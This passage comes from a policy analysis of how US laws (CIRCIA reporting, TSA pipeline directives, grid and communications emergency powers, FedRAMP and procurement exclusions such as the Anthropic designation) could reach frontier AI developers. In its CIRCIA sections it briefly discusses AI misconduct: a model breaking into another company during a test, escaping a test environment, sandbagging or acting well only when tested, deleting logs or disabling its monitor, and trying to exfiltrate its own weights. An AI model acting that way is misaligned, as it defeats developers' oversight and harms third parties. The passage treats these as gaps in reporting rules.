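The cause generally does not matter for the first three, and the 72 hours can begin before the company is certain of the cause. But the result must have happened, so the company does not have to report an attack that a firewall stops in time or a stolen password that it cancels before anyone uses it.

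The table applies these definitions to three cases. The times are invented, and it assumes that the rule covers every company involved.

| Case | What the company learns | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Tuesday noon: the developer's logs show that someone has copied a model to an outside server | The developer | Friday noon |
| Ransomware | Monday 8 a.m.: the developer finds that attackers have locked the servers behind its chatbot. Wednesday 3 p.m.: it pays them | The developer | Thursday 8 a.m. for the incident, 3 p.m. for the payment |
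| A model breaks into another company during a test | Friday noon: the other company finds that an intruder has taken its administrators' passwords | The other company | Monday noon |

### Stolen weights and ransomware

The theft of weights is almost certainly reportable. CISA expects a "large-scale data breach or otherwise meaningful exfiltration of data" to count as a substantial loss of confidentiality, and the weights of a leading model may be the most valuable data its developer owns. The statute also required CISA to consider how sensitive the stolen data is, as well as how much was taken. CISA must share the information with the appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours of receiving the report. They may use it to respond to a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, including from a weapon of mass destruction.

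The start of the 72-hour reporting period would be the hardest part to enforce. If a developer's staff noticed an unexplained transfer on Monday morning and spent a day working out what it was, that delay would seem legitimate, because the period starts only when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. But a developer that wanted more time could investigate slowly, and CISA would struggle to prove when suspicion became reasonable belief.

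If the thief got in by compromising the developer's cloud provider, the fourth result would apply, and the developer would have to report even minor unauthorized access. The provider would have to file its own report only if the incident had a large enough effect on its systems or business.

Distillation probably falls outside the rule. A rival that collects a model's answers through ordinary accounts may violate the developer's terms of service, but it does not need to break into the developer's systems. The developer could therefore lose much of its commercial advantage without having a cyber incident to report.

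CIRCIA, which sets a separate deadline for ransom payments, handles the ransomware case best. The developer in the table could cover both the attack and the payment in a single report by Thursday at 8 a.m. If its insurer or another company paid on its behalf, the developer would still have to report the payment. If the attackers had only threatened to disrupt its systems, the threat would not be reportable, but any payment would be. A locked training cluster would probably be a reportable incident too, since training models is part of the developer's business, even though no customer would notice the interruption.

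### A model that breaks into another company

During a test in 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. CIRCIA makes the company that "experiences" an incident like this report it, which most naturally means the victim.

Even the victim might not have to report. It could be too small for the rule to cover. Unauthorized access alone also doesn't trigger the duty when the intruder comes in directly rather than through a supplier, so the victim would probably not have to report a model that read a few unimportant files and left. It probably would have to report one that took an administrator's password, as in the table, because CISA says even brief access to privileged credentials can be a substantial loss.

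The draft also excludes incidents that someone causes in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner or operator. This exception protects ordinary security testing, and it could apply if the victim had already invited outsiders to look for flaws and the model stayed within the invitation. Without an invitation, the victim made no request, but the developer might argue that the system in question is its own, because CISA refers in one passage to the owner of the system "through which the cyber incident was perpetrated". It could add that CISA would excuse a cloud provider and its customers from reporting if an authorized test of the provider's own software accidentally cut off the customers' service.

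That argument is weak because it would let one company consent to a break-in at another. But if it succeeded, neither company would have to report, so CISA should rule it out in the final text.

The developer would have its own duty to report only if it also suffered a substantial incident. Its own model could cause one, since the definition refers to an "occurrence" and does not require a human attacker. An escape from a test environment might qualify if the model took over the developer's internal servers, but probably not if it only used an internet connection its testers had left open.

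In most such cases, then, the victim would have to report the incident but would know less about it than the developer. The victim could describe an intrusion, while the developer would know which model was responsible, what instructions it had and whether it had done the same thing elsewhere. CIRCIA would not require the developer to tell CISA or even the victim. Nor could CISA use its new subpoena power on the developer, because that power applies only to a covered company that seems to have suffered an incident and failed to report it.

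The developer could report voluntarily, with the same legal protections as for a compulsory report. CISA released a new incident report form in November 2026. According to Mascellino, filers use it to indicate whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. A model that exceeded its developer's instructions could arguably fit the last two categories.

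### Why a dangerous model is not a cyber incident

Many of the discoveries that worry AI safety researchers would happen inside a developer's laboratory, before anyone had suffered harm. For example, a developer might test an unreleased model and find that it can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen. The developer would have no cyber incident to report, because nobody has accessed a system without permission and all the information on its computers is intact.

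Deceptive behavior is slightly harder to classify. CISA uses "integrity" in the technical sense of protecting information from improper modification or destruction. A model that pretends to be less capable than it is, or behaves well only when it detects a test, arguably damages the integrity of the test results in the ordinary sense, but it does not alter anything the developer has stored. If the model deleted records of its own actions or switched off the software that monitored it, the developer might have a cyber incident. Even then, the developer would have to report it only if the damage was substantial, and would initially make that judgment itself.

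CIRCIA also exempts near misses. If a model tried to copy its own weights to an outside server and the developer's defenses blocked the transfer, the attempt would be strong evidence of a loss-of-control risk. CIRCIA excludes it because it failed, just as it excludes a hacker's failed login. Misuse by customers leaves a different gap. If someone used a model to attack an electric utility, the utility might have to report the attack, but the developer would not have to report what it had recorded of the attacker's conversations with the model.

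These limits make sense for the problem Congress had in mind. One of the main reasons for the law was the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software. CISA wants reports to learn attackers' methods and warn other possible victims, and a duty to report every blocked attack could overwhelm it with trivial cases. But a warning about a dangerous AI model may be most useful before the first attack, while the developer can still delay a release or improve its safeguards.

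CISA acknowledges that some other reporting rules cover potential harm and that there are good arguments for doing so, but it concluded that CIRCIA does not allow this. Congress removed "imminent" harm from the definition of a cyber incident and set the minimum effects a reportable incident must have. CISA may raise that threshold but not lower it. The final rule therefore cannot create a general duty to report dangerous capabilities or deceptive behavior. That would take another statute, and some states have already passed their own reporting laws for AI developers.

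CIRCIA could therefore be used to make even an unwilling developer report stolen weights. It would cover serious harm by a model only when the harm was also a cyber incident, and someone other than the developer would often have to report it. CIRCIA would not meet the other three requirements. After learning of a theft, CISA could warn other companies and question the developer, but CIRCIA would not let it order the developer to improve its security, submit its next model for testing or stop training that model.

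## Emergency orders and the pipeline precedent

CISA has spent more than four years on the incident reporting rule that CIRCIA requires. In 2021, TSA imposed a similar duty on the country's largest pipeline companies in less than three weeks, using an emergency power that lets it skip public notice and comment. Two months later, it used the same power to impose baseline security requirements. TSA could not do the same to a frontier AI developer, because its power covers only transportation. Two other emergency powers, over electricity and communications, might apply to a developer's data center, but only in circumstances that have little to do with AI risk.

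### From advice to orders

The federal government gave pipeline companies security advice for almost two decades before it gave them orders. The Department of Transportation issued the original guidelines in 2002, and TSA later replaced them with its own, adding a section on cybersecurity in 2018. *Regulatory Alchemy* (Dempsey, 2021) points out that, by their own terms, the guidelines did "not impose requirements on any person or company".

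TSA also visited companies that agreed to a review. According to TSA's *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024), the agency carried out about 260 reviews of corporate security planning starting in 2003 and about 800 reviews of critical facilities starting in 2009. Congress authorized TSA to use binding pipeline security rules, inspections and penalties in 2007, but TSA did not think it necessary to propose such a rule until 2024.

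On May 8, 2021, the Colonial Pipeline Company announced that it had halted operations because of a ransomware attack by DarkSide, a criminal group based in Russia. The shutdown lasted about a week and affected 5,500 miles of pipeline that supplied gasoline and other fuels to the East Coast. Drivers lined up at gas stations, and some filled bags with fuel.

TSA issued its first directive on May 27. It applied to companies that TSA had told were operating critical pipelines or liquefied natural gas facilities, and it gave them three duties:

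- Report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours.
- Name a cybersecurity coordinator whom officials could reach at any time.
- Compare their defenses with TSA's guidelines, and within 30 days report any gaps and a plan for closing them.

TSA made the companies assess themselves partly because it could not inspect every system quickly enough, according to *Emergency Information Collection Request (ICR)*, an internal memorandum by Roberts, the agency's chief information officer. The guidelines thus became the standard for a mandatory self-assessment. Dempsey noted, however, that the directive did not expressly require companies to make the fixes they identified.

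The reporting duty was broader than the one in CIRCIA. TSA's definition of an incident includes an event that is "reasonably likely to" jeopardize a company's systems or data, so a company may have to report an attack that has not yet done any damage. CIRCIA covers only incidents that have already had a serious effect. If an AI developer were subject to TSA's definition, it might have to report an intruder who had entered its network but not yet reached the model weights.

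TSA went further on July 19 with a second directive, which required specific technical measures against ransomware and other known threats, a plan for responding to attacks, and a yearly third-party review of each company's network design. TSA initially kept the technical measures secret so that attackers could not study them.

### How the emergency power works

TSA's power comes from section 114(l)(2) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, part of the act that created the agency after the September 11 attacks. It works in four steps:

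1. TSA's administrator determines that a directive "must be issued immediately in order to protect transportation security".
2. The administrator issues it without public notice or comment and without the prior approval of the Secretary of Homeland Security. The section overrides other laws and executive orders, including any that require a cost-benefit analysis.
3. The directive lapses after 90 days unless the Transportation Security Oversight Board ratifies it. The Board can also disapprove it sooner, and the administrator can withdraw it.
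4. A ratified directive continues until the expiration date that TSA gave it, usually about a year after it took effect. TSA can then issue a new version, which goes through the same steps.

The section does not require an attack, a presidential declaration or a court's permission. TSA could have acted before the Colonial attack if its administrator had judged the danger urgent enough.

The Board is the main check on the power, but it is not independent. Its seven members are the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General, the heads of four departments (Defense, Homeland Security, Transportation and Treasury), and a presidential appointee representing the National Security Council. All serve in the president's administration, and most may send someone else in their place. The Board ratified the May directive after 37 days. It met in person to discuss the July directive, and DHS's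 *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021) records unanimous agreement that the directive should be in place. TSA's list of ratifications up to August 2024 shows only one directive that the Board did not ratify, and TSA had already replaced that one with a newer version.

The directives cover about 100 of more than 2,200 pipeline companies. TSA chose them mainly by how much fuel they move, and together they carry 85 percent of the hazardous liquids and natural gas transported in the country, according to TSA (2026).

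The penalties for violating a TSA order on surface transportation are modest. Federal law sets a maximum civil penalty of $10,000 per violation, which inflation adjustments have raised to about $14,000, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that ignored one requirement for a year could therefore owe about $5 million. That could matter to a small pipeline company, but a frontier AI developer that spends billions of dollars on computing might pay it rather than comply. TSA does not appear to have announced any fines against pipeline companies under the directives. In 2023 the DHS inspector general found that TSA needed to better track whether companies had done what the 2021 directives required.

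### Objections and the change to outcomes

Pipeline trade associations complained from the start that TSA had not consulted companies enough. They also said the July measures were too prescriptive for an industry where every company's systems differ, and that a badly chosen measure could disrupt operations. Some members of Congress agreed, and in October 2021 Republican senators including Rob Portman and James Lankford asked the DHS inspector general to review how TSA was using its emergency power.

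Companies asked TSA to approve alternatives to particular measures more than 380 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2022). That is almost four requests per covered company, which suggests that the measures suited the companies poorly. But TSA said that, in that first year, no company had notified it of an operational disruption caused by the directive, which had been the more serious fear.

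TSA revised both directives in 2022. It extended the reporting deadline from 12 to 24 hours in May and narrowed its definition of an incident. In July it replaced most of the prescribed technical measures with required results, a change that TSA (2022) said it had developed with extensive input from industry. Companies now had to achieve four security outcomes:

- Keep the systems that run the pipeline separate enough from office networks that each can operate safely if the other is compromised.
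- Prevent unauthorized access to critical systems.
- Monitor those systems continuously and correct problems.
- Install security updates promptly, giving priority to the greatest risks.

Each company chooses its own methods and describes them in a plan. Once TSA approves the plan, the company must follow it, and TSA inspects for compliance. The company must also test its defenses regularly and send TSA the results every year. Letting companies choose their methods solves a common problem in regulating unfamiliar technology, because the agency does not need to know the best method for every company before it issues an order.

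It does need staff who can tell a good plan from a poor one, and some industry analysts doubted that TSA had enough. Companies told TSA that their early plans often needed several rounds of revision because the requirements were confusing. But by January 2026, every covered company had an approved plan. Keeping the paperwork current takes the industry about 80,000 hours a year, according to TSA's *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review* (2026), or about 800 hours per company. That is less than half of one full-time employee's time, although it excludes the cost of the security measures themselves.

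This approach, like the old chemical plant standards, would suit model weights fairly well. For instance, a regulator could require that no single employee be able to copy the weights unnoticed, and let each developer decide how to meet that requirement.

### Railroads, renewals and the courts

TSA extended the approach to railroads in December 2021. It required larger and higher-risk freight railroads, passenger railroads and transit systems to name a coordinator, report incidents within 24 hours, assess their weaknesses and prepare a response plan. It only recommended these steps for smaller and lower-risk operators, according to Insurance Journal (2021).

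The railroads had objected before the directives came out. That November, Thomas Farmer of the Association of American Railroads told a House committee that TSA had never answered a detailed industry proposal for strengthening cybersecurity together, according to Progressive Railroading's *TSA’s new rail-cybersecurity directives are unnecessary, AAR’s Farmer tells Congress*. TSA consulted more widely before adding outcome-based requirements in October 2022. It gave railroads a draft to comment on and held technical meetings with their experts.

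That consultation probably improved the directive, but it also weakened the case for issuing it as an emergency measure. If TSA had time to circulate a draft to the industry, a critic could ask why it did not have time to publish one. TSA could reply that a full rulemaking takes years, and its experience since then supports this.

TSA has issued five basic directives, by GAO's count, and renewed them yearly. Each renewal relies on a finding that the directive must be issued immediately, although the first pipeline directive is now more than five years old. TSA says the threat has persisted and grown, citing warnings about Chinese and Russian hackers. This may well be true, but if the threat has lasted for years, TSA has had plenty of time to write an ordinary rule.

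TSA used a different power for airlines and airports. In March 2023, it ordered some of them to adopt similar measures by amending the security programs its regulations already required them to have. Using that power does not require the Board's ratification, but TSA asked the Board for its opinion anyway, according to DHS's *Recommendation Regarding Emergency Action in Aviation* (2024).

Courts have so far sided with TSA. In *Corbett v. TSA* (2021), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld orders requiring travelers to wear masks during the pandemic, reading the agency's responsibility for transportation security broadly enough to cover infectious disease. In *Grand Trunk Corp. v. TSA* (2025), the Seventh Circuit rejected two railroads' challenge to the rail cybersecurity requirements. No court appears to have ruled against the pipeline directives. TSA had a stronger legal position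 than the Environmental Protection Agency did when it tried to add cybersecurity to water inspections, because Congress had expressly exempted TSA from notice and comment. But all of TSA's victories involved transportation, so they offer little support for using its power outside that sector.

### The permanent rule

On November 7, 2024, TSA proposed a permanent rule to replace its reliance on emergency directives. The rule would require TSA-approved cybersecurity programs at 115 of about 2,105 pipeline systems, 73 of about 620 freight railroads, and 34 of about 92 passenger railroads and transit agencies. It would also cover 71 bus companies, which would only have to report incidents. Companies that need a program would have to evaluate their security every year, and the people testing it could not have a financial interest in the results.

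TSA estimated the cost to industry at about $2.1 billion over ten years. Pipelines account for about $580 million of that, or roughly $5 million per covered system. A leading AI developer could easily afford a program of that size, though protecting weights from a foreign intelligence service might cost far more.

The comment period closed in February 2025, but TSA had not finished the rule by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026). The service noted that President Trump's orders to reduce regulatory burdens could delay or narrow the rule. There was no sign of a final version by early December.

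The directives seem to be continuing in the meantime. TSA renewed both pipeline directives in May 2025, and in January 2026 it asked the White House budget office for three more years of approval to collect the information the second one requires. It made a similar request for its rail and other surface transportation requirements in September, according to ModernAction's *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity Under OMB Review* (2026). The administration has kept binding cybersecurity orders for companies TSA already regulates, even though it generally dislikes new regulation.

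### Whether the precedent would work for AI

TSA could act quickly in 2021 because it had a statute that covered pipelines, a list of the critical companies, guidelines it could turn into requirements, and a disaster the public had noticed. AI developers are easy enough to identify, but the other conditions are missing or only partly met.

The decisive problem is that no law comparable to TSA's statutes puts an agency in charge of the security of AI developers. Section 114 makes TSA responsible for security "in all modes of transportation", and the 2007 act specifically addresses pipelines. Even so, Dempsey thought the language TSA relied on granted regulatory power less explicitly than it could have.

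An official might try to get around this by pointing out that transport companies use AI. If a pipeline company let a frontier model adjust its pumps, TSA could almost certainly order the company to secure the connection or cut it off. The emergency provision does not list who may receive a directive, so a bold administrator could address one to the developer, on the theory that the model had become part of the pipeline's security. That theory might support an order about the software the pipeline used, but it would be much harder to use it to justify an order about how the developer trains its next model or whether it releases that model to the public.

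The Supreme Court has been skeptical of agencies stretching their legal authority in this way. In August 2021 it blocked a national eviction moratorium that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had based on a 1944 law on preventing the spread of disease. The agency argued that evicted tenants might spread the coronavirus, but the Court wanted clearer authority from Congress for such a far-reaching measure. An order halting AI development on the grounds that pipelines use AI would probably fare no better.

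Identifying the companies would be easier for AI than it was for pipelines. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and officials already know who they are. Keeping the list up to date would be the harder problem. The amount of fuel a pipeline carries changes slowly, but a small laboratory could join the leading developers within a year or two and might not disclose its progress.

Guidelines for AI are less mature than pipeline guidelines were in 2021. TSA and its predecessor had revised their pipeline advice for almost two decades, yet the technical measures TSA ordered in July 2021 still needed major changes within a year. Much ordinary cybersecurity guidance would apply to the computers that store model weights, so an agency could probably write a reasonable emergency baseline for them. An emergency standard for judging whether a model is safe to release would be harder to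 write, because experts still disagree about how to test for some of the most serious dangers.

The public could also see the effects of the Colonial attack. Experts had warned for decades that infrastructure was vulnerable, but TSA issued no cybersecurity orders to pipeline companies until drivers were waiting in line for gasoline. The AI incidents of 2026, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI model, have not disrupted daily life in the United States on that scale. The theft of a frontier model might not disrupt it at all until someone used the stolen copy.

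The law allowed TSA to act before a disaster, but the agency waited for one. Fuel was flowing again within about a week of the pipeline attack, so TSA could reasonably tighten security afterward and hope to prevent the next attack. Officials with a similar power over AI might also wait, which would matter more because some of the harm would be permanent. For example, a developer cannot recover a model once thieves have copied it.

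Even if Congress gave an agency an exact copy of TSA's power for AI, the pipeline precedent would support only half of the four requirements:

| Requirement | Closest part of the pipeline directives | What an AI version would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Reports to CISA within 24 hours, including some incidents that have not yet caused harm | Harm caused by a model without a cyber incident |
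| A security baseline | An approved plan, regular tests and inspections | Measures designed for model weights |
| Testing before release | None, since companies test their own defenses and not a product | Access to models and evaluators who can judge them |
| An order to stop | None so far | Clear authority to halt training or withdraw a model |

TSA has used the directives to keep pipelines running, so it has had no reason to order a shutdown. That power lies mostly with the Department of Transportation, which can order a company to suspend use of a hazardous pipeline under a separate safety law.

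### Emergency powers over electricity and communications

Two other laws give the executive branch emergency powers that might directly affect an AI data center. Unlike TSA's directives, both could interrupt a model's operation.

| | Grid security emergency | Wartime control of wire communications |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 16 U.S.C. 824o-1, added in 2015 | 47 U.S.C. 606(d), added in 1942 |
| Who acts | The Secretary of Energy, after a written finding by the President | The President |
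| Trigger | A cyberattack, physical attack, electromagnetic pulse or solar storm that seriously harms the grid or is about to | A proclaimed state or threat of war involving the United States |
| Who must obey | Owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure, and the bodies that oversee grid reliability | Owners of facilities for wire communication |
| Time limit | 15 days, renewable if the President finds a continuing need | Six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if Congress or the President decides |

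No president appears to have declared a grid security emergency. President Trump's declaration of a national energy emergency in January 2025 relied on a different law and did not activate this power.

A large AI data center could plausibly count as a "user" of critical electric infrastructure, because it can draw as much electricity as a city, often directly from the high-voltage grid. If hackers disabled control systems across a region and power ran short, the Secretary could order the data center to reduce its demand, or order the utility to disconnect it, so that hospitals and water plants could keep operating. A training run at the site would stop unless the developer had enough backup power.

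The Secretary may order only what is necessary to protect or restore the reliability of the grid. Discovering that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon would not justify an order, however urgent the danger. The best case for using the power on AI would be a model being used to attack the grid. The Secretary could then argue that cutting power to the computers running the model would protect the grid. If the model had acted without human instructions, the developer might reply that there had been no "malicious act", which the law requires for a cyberattack to justify an order.

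Even a lawful order would have limited effect. The developer would keep the weights and could run the model at another site, perhaps in another country. A data center that generated all its own electricity and had no connection to the grid would probably not be a user.

The communications power is older and more drastic. Congress first gave the President wartime authority over radio, then extended it to telephone and telegraph lines a few weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. During a war or threat of war, the President may close any "facility or station for wire communication", remove its equipment, or let a federal department use or control it, with fair compensation to the owner.

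It is unclear whether a data center is such a facility. The Communications Act defines wire communication broadly, as sending writing, signals, pictures or sounds by wire or cable, and the definition includes equipment and services "incidental to such transmission". A chatbot's answers travel to customers as text over cables, so the government could argue that the computers producing them are covered. The developer could respond that its computers mainly perform calculations, and that having an internet connection does not make a business a telephone company. The developer's argument seems stronger, especially for a site used only for training.

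The President would have a stronger legal basis for ordering network companies to close the data center's internet lines. This would take offline whatever part of a public chatbot runs at that site, but the developer could continue training inside the building if the data was already there. If a court accepted that the data center itself was a communications facility, a federal department could take control of it and perhaps test the models on its computers. That would be an extraordinary way to get access to a model, and the government would have to pay for it.

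For radio stations, the President can also act in a "state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency", but Congress left those words out of the provision on wire communication. To use that provision against a data center connected by cable, the President would have to proclaim a war or a threat of war, and a developer's failure to control its model would be very hard to describe as either.

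## Reaching AI vendors through federal network rules and purchasing

The emergency powers over pipelines, electricity and communications would not let an official tell a frontier AI developer how to secure or test its models. But the federal government is a very large customer, and it can ask for security and testing as a buyer. It can write security terms into its contracts, refuse services that have not passed a review, and order its agencies to remove a product. In 2026 the Defense Department also labeled Anthropic, a leading developer, a risk to its supply chain. These powers cover only the government's own systems and contracts, so a developer willing to lose federal business can avoid them.

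### From statute to agency to contractor

Congress set out the chain of command in 2014, in the section of the U.S. Code titled *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*. The White House budget office sets information security policy for federal agencies, and the Secretary of Homeland Security, mostly through CISA, makes civilian agencies carry it out. The Secretary can issue two kinds of order:

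- A binding operational directive sets requirements for agencies, such as reporting incidents or fixing urgent weaknesses.
- An emergency directive responds to a substantial threat that the Secretary knows of or reasonably suspects. It can tell the head of an agency to take "any lawful action" to protect a system, but the Secretary must give reasons, use the least intrusive means and keep the order as short as practicable.

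Neither kind covers national security systems, or sensitive systems that the Defense Department and intelligence agencies run or have others run for them.

Both can cover computers that a contractor operates on an agency's behalf. But the order goes to the agency, which has to get the contractor to cooperate, normally through their contract. Directive 26-04, which CISA (2026) issued on June 10, shows how this works:

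1. CISA tells civilian agencies to judge each software flaw by four questions. Is the affected system exposed to the public internet? Are attackers already exploiting the flaw? Can they automate the attack? Would it give them partial or total control?
2. If a flaw is as bad as possible on all four, the agency must fix it within three days and check whether an intruder has already used it.
3. The agency reviews its contracts to make sure that companies running or supporting its systems can meet the deadlines.
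4. The contractor accepts any new terms, or the agency looks for another supplier.

If a developer hosted a chatbot for a civilian agency and the server had such a flaw, the agency would have three days to get it fixed. If the contract did not require the developer to act that fast, the agency could negotiate or disconnect, but CISA could not fine the developer. The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" but expects contracting officers to write them into contracts. Agencies had until December 7, 2026 to adopt the timelines.

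Even federal agencies may face little pressure to comply with 26-04. SecurityWeek notes that an earlier directive it builds on did not penalize agencies that missed its deadlines. CISA encourages everyone else to follow its directives voluntarily, but the military technology association AFCEA quotes a CISA official as saying that "our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch".

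AI was one reason for the directive. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA cited AI's effect on the number of known flaws and on the time available to fix them. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, also mentioned AI-enabled threats, although he said discussions had begun months before the announcements of powerful new models, according to CyberScoop's *CISA is rethinking how it prioritizes risks and vulnerabilities* (2026). The directive makes agencies fix their software faster but does not address how developers build or release the models that find the flaws.

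An emergency directive can go further and require agencies to stop using a product. In December 2020, after the SolarWinds attack, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected software immediately. It could probably do the same with an AI service that intruders had compromised.

### The order against Kaspersky

In September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security issued its best-known directive against a single vendor, ordering civilian agencies to remove the products of Kaspersky Lab, an antivirus company based in Moscow. Antivirus software can read almost everything on a computer, and the department feared that Russian intelligence could exploit that access with or without the company's help. Agencies had 30 days to find the products, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to begin it. Kaspersky could respond in writing, but the department confirmed its decision in December.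 Congress also banned the products from all federal systems, including military ones, that month. Kaspersky sued over both measures and lost in the federal appeals court in Washington in 2018.

The order cost Kaspersky little federal revenue, since by its own account sales to federal agencies made up about 0.03 percent of its US subsidiary's business. The damage to its reputation was much greater. The retailer Best Buy stopped selling its products in September 2017, and the company reported that its North American sales fell by about a quarter in 2018. Kaspersky could still legally sell to private customers in the United States until 2024, when the Commerce Department banned those sales under a separate power over technology linked to foreign adversaries. That power would not apply to an American AI developer.

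CISA could order agencies to remove a frontier model in the same way, but it would need an information security reason. It would have one if the model leaked agency documents or contained hidden instructions planted by an intruder. CISA would find it much harder to argue that a model threatened an agency's information because it could help someone outside the agency make a pathogen.

### What FedRAMP checks

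Before an agency puts its data into a commercial cloud service, the service normally needs an authorization through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). The White House budget office created the program in 2011, Congress wrote it into law in 2022, and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, runs it. In the traditional process:

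1. The provider describes its system and chooses a security level according to how much harm a breach could do. The most demanding level, High, has 410 security controls.
2. An accredited private assessor, whom the provider usually pays, tests the controls.
3. A federal agency that wants the service reviews the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.
4. GSA's FedRAMP staff review the package and list the service, so that other agencies can reuse the work.
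5. The provider keeps scanning for weaknesses, reports incidents and undergoes a new assessment every year.

FedRAMP authorization often took a year or more. In March 2025 GSA announced a faster path called FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the written documentation with automated evidence and does not require an agency sponsor. GSA aimed to cut the process to weeks. In August 2025 GSA gave priority to AI chat services that federal employees would use routinely.

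Several leading AI products are available at the High level. Anthropic's Claude models were authorized in June 2025 for High workloads and for two Defense Department levels covering sensitive unclassified data, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, through which agencies use OpenAI's models, and Google's Gemini also have High authorizations. In some of these cases, a cloud company hosts the model for the government, so the review mostly covers that company's data centers and can entirely exclude the developer's own offices and training clusters.

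FedRAMP's purpose is to protect federal data, which leaves out most of what an AI safety official would want to know:

| Question about an AI service | Does FedRAMP examine it? |
|---|---|
| Who can read an agency's prompts and files? | Yes |
| Does the provider fix flaws, keep logs and report breaches? | Yes |
| Could a thief copy the model's weights? | Only from the system under review |
| Can the model help with cyberattacks or biological weapons? | No |
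| Did the developer train the model safely? | No |
| How do the developer's own staff use unreleased models? | No |

A model that gave accurate instructions for making a pathogen could pass the review if it kept the conversation confidential.

### Terms in federal AI contracts

White House memoranda have added some conditions specific to AI. Two from April 2025 cover how agencies use and buy AI generally. When an AI system will help make an important decision, such as one about a person's benefits, the agency must test the system before use, assess its effects and stop using it if it does not meet the minimum safeguards. Contracts must bar vendors from training publicly available models on nonpublic government data without the agency's consent.

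A December 2025 memorandum on large language models carries out President Trump's July 2025 order that agencies buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents, including an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's training, capabilities and limitations. These could help someone studying a model's dangers, but the memorandum is mainly about political bias. It does not require developers to measure whether a model could help with a biological weapon, and President Trump told agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

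The Defense Department has its own terms for buying AI. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. The provision limits the conditions a developer can put on the military's use of its model. The department and Anthropic had already been arguing about such conditions for months.

### Four laws for excluding a vendor

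An agency can usually stop buying from a company without any special law, by letting a contract end or choosing a competitor. The laws below let officials exclude a vendor's products more broadly or more quickly.

| Law | Who decides | Where the exclusion applies | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 U.S.C. 3553 | Homeland Security | Civilian agencies' systems | Kaspersky, 2017 |
| 41 U.S.C. 1323 | Homeland Security, Defense or the Director of National Intelligence, for the agencies each oversees | Those agencies' systems and contracts | Acronis, a Swiss software company, 2025 |
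| 41 U.S.C. 4713 | The head of one agency | That agency's technology purchases | Anthropic, 2026 |
| 10 U.S.C. 3252 | The Secretary of Defense | Defense Department purchases for national security systems | Anthropic, 2026 |

Sections 1323 and 4713 both come from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under section 1323, a council of officials from several agencies investigates a supplier and recommends an order. The supplier gets a notice and 30 days to reply. The intelligence agencies' order against Acronis in September 2025 appears to have been the first under this section. Section 4713 lets one agency act alone and, if it finds an urgent national security need, postpone the supplier's chance to respond. Section 3252 is narrower. Congress passed it in 2010 because it feared that adversaries would slip malicious parts or code into military systems.

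### How the Defense Department designated Anthropic

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms banned using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the department asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate what AI surveillance could do.

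On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If he did not, Hegseth said, the department would designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Hegseth then made formal determinations under sections 3252 and 4713. On March 5 the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

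The government's written case was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence of this. Once a copy of Claude runs on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down, and the department tests each new version before use. Government lawyers later dropped the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version.

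If a federal official ordered the developer to withdraw a dangerous model within 24 hours, the developer could not switch off the copies running on military systems, so the military would have to do it.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the two laws have different procedures for judicial review, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained. Anthropic (2026) stressed in its brief to the appeals court in Washington that the designations rested on separate laws.

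Anthropic won the California case on August 27. Judge Rita Lin held that its conduct did not fit section 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She read the section as aimed at covert acts, not an open argument over contract terms. The department had also skipped required steps. It had not explained why less drastic measures would fail, and its risk assessment had not come from the intelligence official named in its own rules. Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company notice and a chance to respond. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic.

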